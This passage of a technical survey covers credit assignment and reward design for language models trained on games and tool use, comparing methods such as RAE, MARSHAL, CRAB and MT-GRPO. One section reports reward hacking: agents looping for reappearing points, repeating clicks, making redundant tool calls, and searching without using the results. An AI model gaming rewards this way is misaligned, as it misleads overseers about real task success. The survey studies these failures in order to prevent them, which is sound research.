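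In a zero-sum game, the two means both start at zero and receive opposite returns, so $b_{G,1}=-b_{G,0}$ at all times. The winner's advantage is therefore exactly the loser's with the sign reversed, and one mean per game would be enough. With $\alpha=0.95$, that mean is about as noisy as a plain average over 39 plays, which is adequate when a run repeatedly plays the same three games.

The experiments suggest that this small correction matters a great deal. When Liu and colleagues trained without it, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, until the model gave little more than a move such as "bet". Its score on general reasoning benchmarks fell from 44 to 40 percent, and its mathematics score fell from 35 to 12 percent. With RAE, responses stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the general reasoning score rose from 40 to 47 percent. Both runs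 started from the same model, so the 44 percent is presumably a peak that the run without RAE reached before it declined.

The timing of this "thinking collapse" is unclear. Liu and colleagues put it within 100 training steps in their results but after 200 in their introduction. In an appendix, they place the fall in mathematics at around step 150 and say it came exactly when the reasoning disappeared.

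They blame the variance of the gradient. That may be part of the explanation, but by the arithmetic above it is incomplete unless one role wins most of the time. The first mover would have to win about 85 percent of games for the average squared credit to halve. The training program also uses each batch twice and clips the second pass, so a bad baseline no longer cancels exactly.

There is also evidence that a shared baseline need not cause a collapse. When Yuan and colleagues removed the separation of roles from MARSHAL, their self-play method, their models still played competently. They started from a model that had already learned to reason and penalized it for drifting from its starting point, whereas SPIRAL used no such penalty. Either difference could have protected the reasoning.

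### When every game ends the same way

A role baseline removes the predictable part of the result, so nothing is left when the result is entirely predictable. Wang and colleagues observed this in self-play on language games, where players bargain or try to trick each other into saying a secret word. In a negotiation game, the training reward and game length rose as expected, but the win rate against a fixed commercial model fell. Nearly all self-play games had begun to end the same way, so the baseline equalled the return and the advantage went to zero.

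Something similar happens more slowly in SPIRAL's three games. When Li and colleagues trained four models on these games, draws rose from 7–13 percent of games in the first 20 steps to 25–31 percent in the last 20. Perfect play in tic-tac-toe always leads to a draw, so some of the increase comes from better play.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, DEPT, changes the baseline when results become uniform and stop shifting. For trajectories with the most common result, it reduces credit by moving the baseline towards the highest average return in the run's history. For all others, it increases credit by moving the baseline towards the lowest average return.

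This baseline depends on the result, and therefore on the actions, so it biases the gradient. Suppose most games are draws, the highest past average is 0.6 and the lowest is −0.6. At full strength, a draw gets 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 and a loss gets −1 + 0.6 = −0.4, so the update penalizes a draw more than a loss. This bias may be worth accepting as a way to force exploration. With a four-billion-parameter model, DEPT scored 56.7, 32.4 and 34.1 on three games against commercial models, while the best of the other methods on each game scored 45.9, 20.7 and 27.9.

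Those other methods included GRPO, SPIRAL and MARSHAL, and their ranking changed from game to game. SPIRAL scored highest of the three in the secret-word game, with 45.9 against 42.0 for GRPO and 40.9 for MARSHAL. In the negotiation game, MARSHAL scored highest with 20.7 and SPIRAL lowest with 16.8. In the third game, all three were within 0.3 points of each other.

### MARSHAL: first sum, then normalize

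SPIRAL's estimator does not use what happens during a game. Yuan and colleagues wanted credit to vary from turn to turn, which is possible in Mini Hanabi because the game awards points for played cards.

GRPO already had a version for per-turn rewards. It subtracts the average reward from each reward, divides by the standard deviation, and then sums the results from turn $k$ to the end. This subtracts the average once for every remaining turn. If the average is 0.25 points per turn and we ignore the division, a player who earns one point gets 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0 on the first turn of a four-turn game, but 1 − 8 × 0.25 = −1 on the first turn of an eight-turn game. Because a game's length depends partly on the moves, the amount subtracted is not a valid baseline, and it biases the update against long games.

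MARSHAL reverses the order, which Yuan and colleagues describe as "first sum, then normalize". It adds up the actual rewards from turn $k$ onwards and then subtracts one average:

$$R_k=\sum_{j=k}^{K}r_j,\qquad A_k=R_k-\mathrm{mean}(\mathbf R^p)$$

Here $\mathbf R^p$ contains the returns from all turns of all trajectories in role $p$. The separate averages for each role serve the same purpose as SPIRAL's running means but are computed from the current batch. Despite the name, the formula does not divide by the standard deviation. The training objective still divides by the number of turns and by the length of each response, so it keeps GRPO's length bias.

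Subtracting the same average return at every turn is crude because later turns have fewer points left to score. Suppose every Hanabi game lasted four turns and the players scored a point on the second and fourth. The returns would be 2, 2, 1 and 1, with an average of 1.5. The first two turns would get +0.5 and the last two −0.5, although every game went as usual. This error depends only on the stage of the game and cancels in the average update, but it adds noise.

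MT-GRPO, another method from 2025, compares each turn's reward only with rewards at the same turn of other games. Yuan and colleagues object that few games reach the later turns, which makes the averages for those turns unreliable, and that the comparison uses immediate rewards instead of long-term results. In their test with models trained on tic-tac-toe, MARSHAL scored 53.7 on that game and MT-GRPO scored 50.1. On Mini Hanabi, MARSHAL scored 50.5 and MT-GRPO 36.7, while MT-GRPO scored slightly higher on Kuhn poker.

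### What differs between turns in tic-tac-toe?

Tic-tac-toe gives no reward for a good move until the game ends, so MARSHAL's turn-level credit can differ between turns in that game only because of two auxiliary rewards. The model gets 0.05 for each response in the correct format and up to 0.5 for a short one.

Under MARSHAL's default settings, the average length is 1,700 tokens. The length bonus is then about 0.085, so each turn earns roughly 0.135 in total. Yuan and colleagues score a tic-tac-toe win as 2, so in a four-turn win the return is about 2.54 at the first turn and 2.14 at the last. The difference comes from how many responses were still to come, not from which move won the game.

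Their ablation, which removed one component at a time, nevertheless shows large effects. Where a cell has two scores, the first is for moving first and the second for moving second. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Trained on | Tested on | Full MARSHAL | Without turn-level credit | Without role groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Tic-tac-toe | 75.30 / 32.10 | 74.60 / 24.15 | 82.70 / 31.20 |
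| Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | 74.15 / 3.42 | 80.26 / 28.35 | 70.89 / 11.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Mini Hanabi | 50.48 | 34.80 | 44.10 |
| Kuhn poker | Kuhn poker | 79.04 / 22.49 | 92.49 / 21.02 | 75.37 / 19.55 |
| Kuhn poker | Leduc Hold'em | 63.94 / 62.10 | 32.26 / 31.23 | 35.73 / 21.50 |
| Mini Hanabi | Mini Hanabi | 55.55 | 53.20 | 52.50 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that turn-level credit and a separate baseline for each role are both essential. Most of the reported scores support this, but several do not. The Kuhn poker specialist scored 92.49 as first mover without turn-level credit and 79.04 with it. The tic-tac-toe specialist did better as first mover when both roles shared a baseline.

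The first of these contrary results is probably noise. In chips, the two scores are average losses of 0.074 and 0.107 per game against an opponent that plays a Nash equilibrium, a strategy no opponent can exploit. The gap of 0.033 is smaller than its standard error, which is at least 0.044 even with 1,000 games per score, because at least one chip changes hands in every game of Kuhn poker. The whole scale from 0 to 100 covers only about a quarter of a chip here, so the Kuhn poker scores are weak evidence in either direction.

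The tic-tac-toe results are firmer. Turn-level credit improved the second mover's results by about four standard errors, and role groups worsened the first mover's by about four. The trained models did differ, though another training run might have changed their ranking.

Response length is a plausible reason that turn-level credit helped, even if the moves in tic-tac-toe get no better credit. Turn-level credit keeps the bonuses for earlier responses out of the credit for later ones, which may make brevity easier to learn. In a separate experiment, Yuan and colleagues removed the length bonus from tic-tac-toe training. The score on Mini Hanabi fell from 50.48 to 38.18, nearly as far as it fell without turn-level credit, and the share of Mini Hanabi games lost to overlong responses rose from 9.6 to 20.4 percent.

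Mini Hanabi, the game with real rewards during play, should benefit most from turn-level credit, but the Hanabi specialist gained only 2.35 points from it. Yuan and colleagues also used SPIRAL's estimator, RAE, to train one model on all three of their games. That model scored 24.9 on Mini Hanabi, against 54.3 with their own method, and they attribute the gap to coarse credit. But the specialist without turn-level credit still reached 53.2, and the model scored 30.0 before any training, so something else probably went wrong in the RAE run.

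### CRAB: a baseline for hundreds of games

A running mean is a useful baseline only after many games of the same kind. Li and colleagues had a language model write 26 new two-player games and added SPIRAL's three. They then varied the rules and board sizes to get 163 further versions, and any one version came up only a few times in training. If a running mean starts at zero with $\alpha=0.95$ and a role's true average is 0.4, the mean reaches only about 0.09 after five games, which is hardly better than having no baseline.

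Their estimator, CRAB, combines two guesses. The program plays each sampled version $G=5$ times per update, so every trajectory has at least $K'=4$ others with the same game and role. Their average result, $\bar y_{-i}$, is the first guess. The second, $m$, is a prediction from a linear model, which adds up one weight for each feature of the rules, the board size and the role. The program fits this model to all earlier batches, so it can make a prediction even for a version that nobody has played yet. The baseline is

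$$b_i=\frac{K'\,\bar y_{-i}+\kappa\,m}{K'+\kappa}$$

The prediction gets the same weight as $\kappa$ games. Li and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 4, which gives both guesses equal weight when $K'=4$. Statisticians call this method shrinkage because it pulls a noisy average towards a more stable value.

Suppose the first mover's five results are +1, +1, +1, 0 and −1, and the linear model predicts 0.05. For one of the wins, the other four results average 0.25, so the baseline is 0.15 and the advantage is +0.85. For the loss, the other four average 0.75, so the baseline is 0.40 and the advantage is −1.40.

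CRAB then subtracts a further term at each turn:

$$A_k=R_i-b_i-\lambda V(s_k),\qquad\lambda=0.5$$

A fixed program uses the game's rules to compute $V(s_k)$, a rough value for the position that ranges from −1 to 1. In board games, the program searches two moves ahead for a forced result and, if it finds none, plays 16 random games. If the winning player in the example reaches a position that is already won, with $V=1$, its next move gets 0.35 instead of 0.85. Potential-based shaping also uses position values, but it adds the changes in those values to the reward.

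None of these quantities depends on the action that CRAB evaluates. The average comes from other games, the prediction from earlier batches, and the position value from the situation before the move. The gradient therefore stays unbiased even if all three are poor estimates. The average also needs to cover only one role, because the opponent's result in the same game is $-R_i$, and including it would make the average depend on the trajectory's own result.

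Li and colleagues froze a model late in training and measured how far each baseline was from the true average return. The mean squared error was 0.240 for the average of the other games, 0.129 for the linear prediction and 0.096 for the combination of the two. The results themselves had a variance of about 0.92, which no baseline of this kind can reduce. Under the assumptions of their proof, the variance of the update is roughly proportional to the sum of the baseline's error and the variance of the results. Compared with averaging the other games, the combination lowers that sum from 1.16 to 1.02, about 12 percent.

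CRAB was also compared with RAE on four models, with the same games and starting points. The scores are averages over 13 reasoning benchmarks.

| Model | Before self-play | With RAE | With CRAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 62.5 | 62.7 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 70.3 | 72.0 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 47.9 | 47.3 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 65.1 | 64.9 | 65.4 |

CRAB scored higher on every model, by 0.5 to 2.2 points. On the smallest model, RAE also fell below its starting score by step 40 and recovered only at the end of training.

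It is less clear which part of CRAB produces its lead. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with one game per version, which leaves no other games to average, and CRAB kept its lead. They attribute this to the linear prediction. But CRAB also used its position values in both experiments, and RAE did not, so the lead could come from either.

These benchmarks test reasoning rather than skill at the games. On new versions of the games, a model trained with CRAB on the large collection beat one trained with RAE on SPIRAL's three games in 62.7 percent of short series. Both models had first learned from a larger model's games, and the CRAB model was already stronger before self-play. Against a common opponent, self-play raised the CRAB model's share of series won from 39.7 to 42.5 percent and the RAE model's from 26.7 to 33.5 percent.

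### Why not use a fixed opponent?

A fixed opponent would make the correct credit more stable, since only one player changes, but an opponent of the right strength is hard to find. When Liu and colleagues trained a model against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the model won none of its games at step 16, which left the update with no wins to compare with the losses. By step 384 it won 62.5 percent. Self-play keeps the two sides close to even throughout training, when wins and losses are most informative.

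Liu and colleagues interpret the rise in win rate to 62.5 percent as exploitation of a static opponent's weaknesses, but ordinary learning would also raise the win rate. Their better evidence is that training against fixed opponents produced smaller gains on reasoning benchmarks than self-play did. Training against a random player failed.

Yuan and colleagues found a clearer trade-off. They trained a tic-tac-toe specialist against the same search program later used to test it. The specialist scored 88.0 moving first and 42.0 moving second, compared with 75.3 and 32.1 for the self-play model. Against a stronger version of the program, the specialist did better than the self-play model when moving second but worse when moving first. On Mini Hanabi, which neither model had trained on, the specialist scored 34.9 and the self-play model scored 50.5.

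The Kuhn poker specialist, trained against a Nash equilibrium opponent, did much worse. It scored zero on every game except Kuhn poker and lost every tic-tac-toe match. That looks more like an inability to produce legal moves than bad strategy.

In such games, an equilibrium opponent is also a poor source of credit because it plays so that several choices give the same expected return. In Kuhn poker, a first mover who holds the lowest card loses one chip on average against this opponent, whether it bluffs or passes. Both moves have a true advantage of zero, so training against this opponent cannot teach the player how often to bluff. One of the moves would be better against an opponent that calls too often or too rarely.

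### More than two players

SPIRAL, MARSHAL and GameSmith all use two-player games, and Yuan and colleagues leave larger groups to future work. With unequal teams, returns may no longer average to zero across players. If four players face one and win 60 percent of the time, the average return is +0.2 for each of the four and −0.2 for the fifth. The average over all five is +0.12, so a single baseline would be fairly close to the larger team's average return but far from the lone player's.

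*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies games such as Werewolves, in which four to six players belong to two teams and some hide their identity. Training applies trajectory-level GRPO to groups of eight games with the same roles and seats. GRPO therefore compares each trajectory only with others in the same role, so it needs no separate role baseline.

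They tried three arrangements, starting from a model that won 56.7 percent of its games against a fixed opponent, Gemma-3-27B:

- the learner plays one seat, with frozen copies of its starting version as teammates, against Gemma;
- the learner plays a whole team against Gemma;
- the learner plays both teams, with a separate advantage for each.

Early in training, the choice of arrangement made little difference. After 40 steps, the single-seat model won 68.1 percent of games against Gemma and the self-play model won 68.6 percent, although the self-play model had not trained against Gemma. The whole-team model reached 67.5 percent after 60 steps. Over longer runs, He and colleagues found that single-seat training was the best and most stable. It reached 81.1 percent on the training games and 54.4 percent on three games not used in training. Whole-team training reached 80.3 percent on the training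 games, but its results on the other three levelled off.

The ranking of the three arrangements on unfamiliar games is uncertain because results vary so much between identical runs. A second single-seat run with the same settings won 81.4 percent of the training games but only 38.1 percent of the unfamiliar ones, slightly less than before reinforcement learning began.

Teams also create a credit problem that two-player games lack. A villager who argues well may still lose because a teammate votes for the wrong person, and whole-team training penalizes both equally. Single-seat training updates only one player, but that player's result still depends on what the frozen teammates do. He et al. cite other work from 2026 in which win-or-lose rewards alone did not reliably teach players to find the hidden side. Such rewards clearly improved play in their own runs, but none of the methods they used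 there separates one teammate's contribution from another's.

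## What can the rules of a game say about a turn before the game ends?

After each turn, the code that enforces a game's rules can check whether the move was legal, whether a tool ran or how many points a player gained. Any such check can serve as a process signal, a number assigned to a turn before the game ends, without a reward model. But each check measures something narrower than good play, and training increases whatever the check measures.

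### What code can check

| Signal | What it measures | How a model can collect it without playing better |
|---|---|---|
| Legal move in the correct format | Whether the program can read and carry out the response | Play any legal move, however bad |
| Tool call that ran | Whether the call was well formed and returned no error | Repeat a harmless call |
| Points or chips gained | Progress in the game's own score | Take points that don't help to win, or that keep reappearing |
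| Subgoal reached | An event that usually comes before a win | Undo the step and repeat it, or reach the subgoal in a way that blocks the win |
| A formula's score for a position | Features that usually accompany winning, such as extra pieces in chess | Take a piece and lose the game |

Format rewards are the least controversial. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) found that adding one to the outcome reward consistently improved search agents and sped up their training. It helped most with base models, which have had little training in following instructions. If such a model leaves out the tags around its query, the search engine never receives the query, so searching can't help the model answer correctly. Once the model always gets the format right, it learns nothing more from this reward. If the program gives the reward on every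 turn, as MARSHAL does, longer games also receive more total reward.

A reward for tool calls has the same weakness to a greater degree. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) gives 0.1 for each turn with a valid tool call, up to a total of 1, alongside +1 for success and −1 for failure. The cap keeps a failed attempt from scoring higher than a successful one, but ten such turns still add as much to the expected reward as raising the chance of success by 50 percentage points.

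Agents can exploit points even when the game itself awards them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent trained on the score found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there without finishing the race and scored 20 percent more than human players on average. In StarCraft II, agents rewarded for damaging enemy units let the enemies' shields regenerate so they could damage them again. These agents were not language models, but both exploits came from the combination of reward and game, which a language model would face too.

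A formula's score is the riskiest signal to use directly as a reward, because a model can increase the features in the formula while playing the game worse. CRAB avoids this by using its position value only as a baseline.

### Terminal, delayed and per-turn rewards

Suppose the program has computed a reward for each turn. It must still decide when to hand the rewards out. Wei and colleagues compare three arrangements:

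- a terminal reward, which depends only on the final result;
- a delayed reward, which adds the turn rewards to the final result and pays the total at the end;
- per-turn rewards, which the program pays on the turns that earned them.

The last two have the same total, so in principle they favour the same play. They differ in how much information the training program gets about what each turn earned.

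GRPO can use a terminal or delayed reward without modification. For per-turn rewards, Wei and colleagues propose multi-turn GRPO (MT-GRPO). At each turn $l$ before the last, it compares a trajectory's reward with those of the other responses in its group, and divides by their standard deviation, to get an intermediate advantage $A^I_{i,l}$. It does the same with the final results to get an outcome advantage $A^O_i$. The credit for turn $k$ of $K$ is

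$$A_{i,k}=\sum_{l=k}^{K-1}\alpha^{l-k}A^I_{i,l}+\alpha^{K-k}A^O_i$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later turns count. With two turns, the first gets $A^I_{i,1}+\alpha A^O_i$ and the second gets $A^O_i$ alone.

To see the difference, take four attempts at a question in which the model searches once and then answers. A search earns 0.7 if it finds the answer and 0.2 if it merely runs, and a right answer earns 1. With $\alpha=1$, the credits are:

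| Search | Answer | Merged rewards, both turns | MT-GRPO, search turn | MT-GRPO, answer turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found it | Right | +1.63 | +2.73 | +1.73 |
| Found it | Wrong | 0 | +0.42 | −0.58 |
| Missed it | Wrong | −0.82 | −1.58 | −0.58 |
| Missed it | Wrong | −0.82 | −1.58 | −0.58 |

In the second row, the model's search found the answer, but the model still got the question wrong. Merged rewards don't penalize the wrong answer because the reward for the search offsets it. MT-GRPO credits the search and penalizes the answer.

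Wei and colleagues tested this on trivia questions with Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. The model could search Wikipedia once and then had to answer. Code gave a reward of 0.2 if the search ran and 0.5 if the results contained an accepted answer. Most of the final reward was for a correct answer, with small amounts for format.

| Training | Searches that ran | Answer among the results | Exact match |
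|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% | 5% |
| Terminal reward, GRPO | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Delayed reward, GRPO | 100% | 74% | 33% |
| Per-turn rewards, MT-GRPO | 100% | 79% | 50% |

The model trained with the terminal reward scored zero, which is lower than the untrained model, so training must have broken something. Its format score also collapsed, although the terminal reward included format. The zero is therefore poor evidence about what outcome rewards can do in general. Later in the same paper, a search agent that other researchers had trained with GRPO and outcome rewards alone got 56 percent of questions from the same trivia collection exactly right, though it could search more than once.

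The comparison between 33 and 50 percent is more informative. The two models searched about equally well, so most of the gain came from the answer turn, as expected from the second row of the worked example. But MT-GRPO also changes how much each reward counts. It divides the search rewards by their own standard deviation, so multiplying them all by ten wouldn't change the credits. The designers' weights, 0.5 for finding the answer and 1 for giving it, therefore no longer determine the trade-off between the two. This means MT-GRPO doesn't maximize the same total as training with the delayed reward does, and some of its lead may come from the different weighting.

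The method needs too many trajectories to be practical in longer games. A fair comparison at turn 2 requires several responses from the same position, and each response leads to a new position that requires several more. With groups of $G$, a task of $K$ turns takes $G^{K-1}$ trajectories. The experiment used $G=21$, so two turns take 21 trajectories, three take 441 and ten take about 794 billion. Every trajectory must also have the same number of turns, which few real games allow.

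### Which of the later results rely on a judge?

For longer tasks, Wei and colleagues switch to PPO, which uses a critic and needs no branching. Their search agent with per-turn rewards averages 44.7 percent exact matches across seven question sets, compared with 43.2 with outcome rewards only and 42.9 with merged rewards. The per-turn rewards come from a language-model judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which sees the correct answer, so the result is not evidence for rewards computed by rules. However, code could check much of what the judge assesses, such as the format, the number of searches so far and whether the answer appears in the results.

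Their other experiment uses only rule-based rewards. A model with three billion parameters played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them. Trained with PPO, it solved 38.3 percent of puzzles with a terminal reward, 50.8 percent with merged rewards and 65.6 percent with per-turn rewards.

Each puzzle had only one box, so the reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target came only when the puzzle was solved and the game ended. Until then, the only rewards were 0.5 for a well-structured response and −0.1 for each step with the puzzle unsolved, and neither distinguishes a good push from a bad one. The improvement from 50.8 to 65.6 percent must have come from something other than the box reward. Perhaps the model learned the format faster, or the critic could predict separate rewards more easily.

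### The same turn in different positions

A cheaper version of MT-GRPO compares separate games at the same turn number, by which time they have usually reached different positions.

Suppose half the games reach a rich position, where a good move earns 3 points and a bad one 2, and half reach a poor position, where a good move earns 1 and a bad one 0. If the model plays good and bad moves equally often, the average score is 1.5. Subtracting that average from each score gives the bad move in the rich position +0.5 and the good move in the poor position −0.5. Subtracting the average for each position instead would give every good move +0.5 and every bad one −0.5.

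This is another case where the credit is wrong but the gradient is unbiased. The error is the same for both moves in a position, so it cancels in the average update for that turn. In a small batch, though, it can outweigh the real difference between the moves. Zhang states that a clean comparison requires the program to restore the same position before each move and continue from both in the same way.

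In games of varying length, the errors do not cancel for earlier turns, which biases the gradient. MT-GRPO credits an early move with the results of comparisons between games at later turns. At turn 3, it compares a game only with others that got that far, so the average credit from turn 3 is zero. A move that keeps the game going until turn 3 therefore gets no credit, on average, for the points scored there.

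### Potential-based shaping

Adding rewards to guide a learner, called shaping, can change which strategy is best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a cyclist who loses 1 point per step and gains 100 for reaching a goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. The cyclist now gains 2 points for a step forward and loses 1 for a step back, so riding back and forth can earn 1 point per round trip indefinitely. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated bicycle similarly rode in circles around its starting point.

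The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every position $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds to each turn's reward the change in potential:

$$F_k=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A step back now costs the cyclist the 3 points that the step forward earned. The theorem states that this kind of shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever the potential is.

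The proof for a game that ends takes one line. Let the game end after turn $T$ in the position $s_{T+1}$, and let $Z_k$ be the original return from turn $k$. The shaped return is

$$\sum_{j=k}^{T}\gamma^{j-k}\big(r_j+\gamma\,\Phi(s_{j+1})-\Phi(s_j)\big)=Z_k-\Phi(s_k)+\gamma^{T-k+1}\,\Phi(s_{T+1})$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice in the sum with the same power of $\gamma$. It is added for the turn that reaches the position and subtracted for the turn that leaves it, so the two terms cancel. If the potential at the end of the game is zero, only the first potential remains, and the shaped return is $Z_k-\Phi(s_k)$.

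The amount subtracted depends on the player's position at turn $k$, not on what the player does from there. From any given position, every policy's expected return falls by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The value of the position and the expected return of each move available there also fall by that amount, so every advantage stays the same.

Two recent papers restate the theorem for language-model agents. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves the undiscounted version, but its experiments set the potential to zero everywhere and use only the final result. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) lets the potential depend on the whole history, provided that shaping uses the same discount factor as the return and the potential is zero at the end.

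Requiring the final potential to be zero keeps shaping rewards for actions such as tool calls from becoming ordinary bonuses for those actions. Suppose the potential is 0.1 times the number of calls so far. Each call immediately adds 0.1 to the reward, and the last turn subtracts the total because the potential must return to zero. Ten calls therefore add 1 point, and the last turn subtracts 1.

The theorem does not apply to most turn rewards in use, which are ordinary bonuses. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) distinguishes a bonus for reaching a milestone once from a bonus that a learner can collect at every step. The one-time bonus cannot accumulate, though it can still change which trajectory scores highest. A bonus available at every step is worse because it can reward the learner for delaying the end of the game.

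### Shaping the A/B game

Without discounting, the ideal potential in the A/B game is the true value of each position: 0.45 at the start, 0.6 after A, 0.3 after B and 0 at the end.

| Game | Reward for the first move | Reward for the second move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then a win | 0.6 − 0.45 = +0.15 | 1 − 0.6 = +0.40 | +0.55 |
| A, then a loss | 0.6 − 0.45 = +0.15 | 0 − 0.6 = −0.60 | −0.45 |
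| B, then a win | 0.3 − 0.45 = −0.15 | 1 − 0.3 = +0.70 | +0.55 |
| B, then a loss | 0.3 − 0.45 = −0.15 | 0 − 0.3 = −0.30 | −0.45 |

The reward for the first move now equals its advantage, and the total reward for each game is the outcome minus 0.45. Whether this helps with credit assignment depends on how the training program uses the rewards.

Crediting each move with the full return gives the first move the total from the last column. After B and a win, B gets +0.55, the same misleading credit as with a plain baseline of 0.45. The second move gets the outcome minus 0.6 or minus 0.3, depending on the position. Shaping with full returns is therefore the same as subtracting a baseline $\Phi(s_k)$ that depends on the position. The second move's credit improves slightly, with its average squared distance from the true advantage falling from about 0.18 to 0.16, but the first move's distance stays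 at 0.225.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for learners that keep a table of estimated returns for each move, shaping has the same effect on updates as starting the table from the potential. In trajectory-level GRPO, shaping has no effect. All trajectories in a group start from the same position, so shaping lowers their totals by the same amount, and subtracting the group average removes that amount.

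To remove luck from the first move's credit, the program has to ignore later rewards and use only the +0.15 or −0.15. The standard deviation of B's credit then drops from 0.46 to zero, though in most games some variance would remain because the opponent's reply affects which position comes next. This credit is accurate only if the potential is accurate. For example, a formula that counts pieces might give 0.4 after A and 0.5 after B because B captures a piece, even if A is the better move.

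| Average credit for the first move | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True advantage | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Full return, true values as potential | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Full return, faulty formula | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Next reward only, true values as potential | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Next reward only, faulty formula | −0.05 | +0.05 |

The faulty formula does not change the average update when the learner uses full returns, because any function of the position is a valid baseline. But cutting off later rewards trains the learner towards the worse move, and more games only make this more certain. The theorem does not apply in this case because it concerns the sum of all the rewards.

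The same applies to the potential that counted tool calls. If later rewards are cut off, the deduction on the last turn never reaches the earlier turns, and each call keeps its 0.1. *PGPO* (2026) uses potential differences to train multi-turn agents, estimating the potentials from groups of trajectories that pass through the same position. Its one-step differences are less noisy than the final result, but their accuracy depends on those estimates.

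Wei and colleagues report a failure that fits this pattern in a variant of their search agent, where PPO treated every turn as a separate training example with its own reward. These agents often collected high turn rewards and still gave wrong answers. With per-turn rewards, the variant averaged 29.3 percent exact matches, against 44.7 percent for ordinary PPO. But cutting off later rewards can't be the whole explanation, because the variant also did badly when every turn received the final result as its reward (33.5 against 43.2 percent).

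### Language models that collected the rewards

Language-model agents do exploit turn rewards. In *WorkForceAgent-R1*, Zhuang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained models to operate workplace software in a web browser, scoring each step against a recorded correct action. When they gave partial credit for text that resembled the correct action, the average reward quickly rose to nearly 0.6, but the model had learned to repeat the most common click in its prompts, and its responses shrank to almost nothing. When they gave partial credit only for the details of an action, such as which button to click, the model kept writing actions without end after its answer should have stopped. Training was stable with a stricter reward, which gave 1 for an exact match and 0.1 for the right type of action. So a reward on every turn need not lead to exploitation, but this one required a known correct action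 for each step, which poker, for example, doesn't supply.

In several other cases, models made too many tool calls. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports very high call rates and many redundant actions when any call earned a reward. In *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), a model rewarded only for matching each call's goal to the task made 5.36 calls per question, and its accuracy on search questions fell sharply to 34.6 percent. A model trained with the full reward, which also checked whether calls brought new information and penalized repeated goals, made 1.55 calls per question.

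The opposite failure also occurs. *S1-VL* (2026), which trains a model to answer scientific questions about images, used a tool score that was perfect when the model made no calls, and the model stopped using tools. Adding a bonus for making at least one call, which the model can receive only once, fixed this.

A less visible problem is a call that runs but contributes nothing. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this "tool-call hacking". It describes research agents, trained on format and final answers, that searched as required but reasoned as though they had not read the results. Such an agent gives the same answer even when the content of the search results is changed. Ma and colleagues first reward the agent for citing the sources it uses, but code can check only that a cited source exists, so an agent could cite sources at random. They therefore add a reward based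 on whether the agent's judgement of the cited evidence's usefulness changes when that evidence is altered.

Designers have tried several other defences. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a chemistry agent by comparing its tool calls with a reference list. They report that some reward designs caused problems, including excessive calls and failure to finish. An agent can inflate a reward based on recall, the share of the needed calls that it made, by making more calls, because recall doesn't penalise useless ones. An agent that makes all three needed calls and fifteen useless ones has a recall of 1. Its F1 score, which also accounts for the share of its calls that were needed, is 0.29.

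*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses code to protect a reward that partly relies on a judge. The judge looks for repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, and an agent can mislead it by running the same test several times. The added rules give −1 to a step that shows a known trick, such as consecutive repetition, and 0 to any other step. Because these rules never give a positive reward, a model cannot accumulate points from them, but it could avoid penalties by doing less, as S1-VL did.

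*OpenReward* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rewards good tool choices only if the final answer is correct. This stops a model from offsetting a wrong answer with rewards for tool calls, but a model that seldom succeeds also seldom gets the extra guidance. *MUA-RL* (2025) drops format and tool rewards, partly to prevent such exploitation, and gives a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise.

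## Can a turn's worth be measured by replaying from the middle of the game?

A game program can usually save a position and return to it later. This allows a direct test of a move: go back to a position, let the current model play on from it several times, and average the results. These extra games are continuation rollouts. A move's credit is the change in that average:

$$\hat V(s)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}R_j,\qquad \hat A_k=r_k+\hat V(s_{k+1})-\hat V(s_k)$$

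Here $R_j$ is the result of continuation $j$, and $r_k$ is any reward the game gives at turn $k$. In the A/B game, enough continuations would give a value of 0.45 at the start and 0.30 after B. B's credit is −0.15 even if the recorded game was a win, because the calculation doesn't use the recorded result.

In a game with an opponent, the position $s_{k+1}$ already includes the opponent's reply. If the opponent happened to blunder, the formula credits the learner's move with the resulting gain. This error averages out over many games, but the program can avoid it by saving the position just before the reply, so that the opponent chooses again in each continuation.

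### From step labels to VinePPO

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used continuations to label the steps of mathematical solutions. A separate language model completed the solution eight times from each step. The step's "soft" label is the share of completions that reach the right answer, and its "hard" label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise.

Hard labels discard much of the information. With eight continuations, the position after B would count as good 94 percent of the time, although the learner wins only 30 percent of games from there. The position after A would almost always count as good too, so the labels would barely distinguish the two moves.

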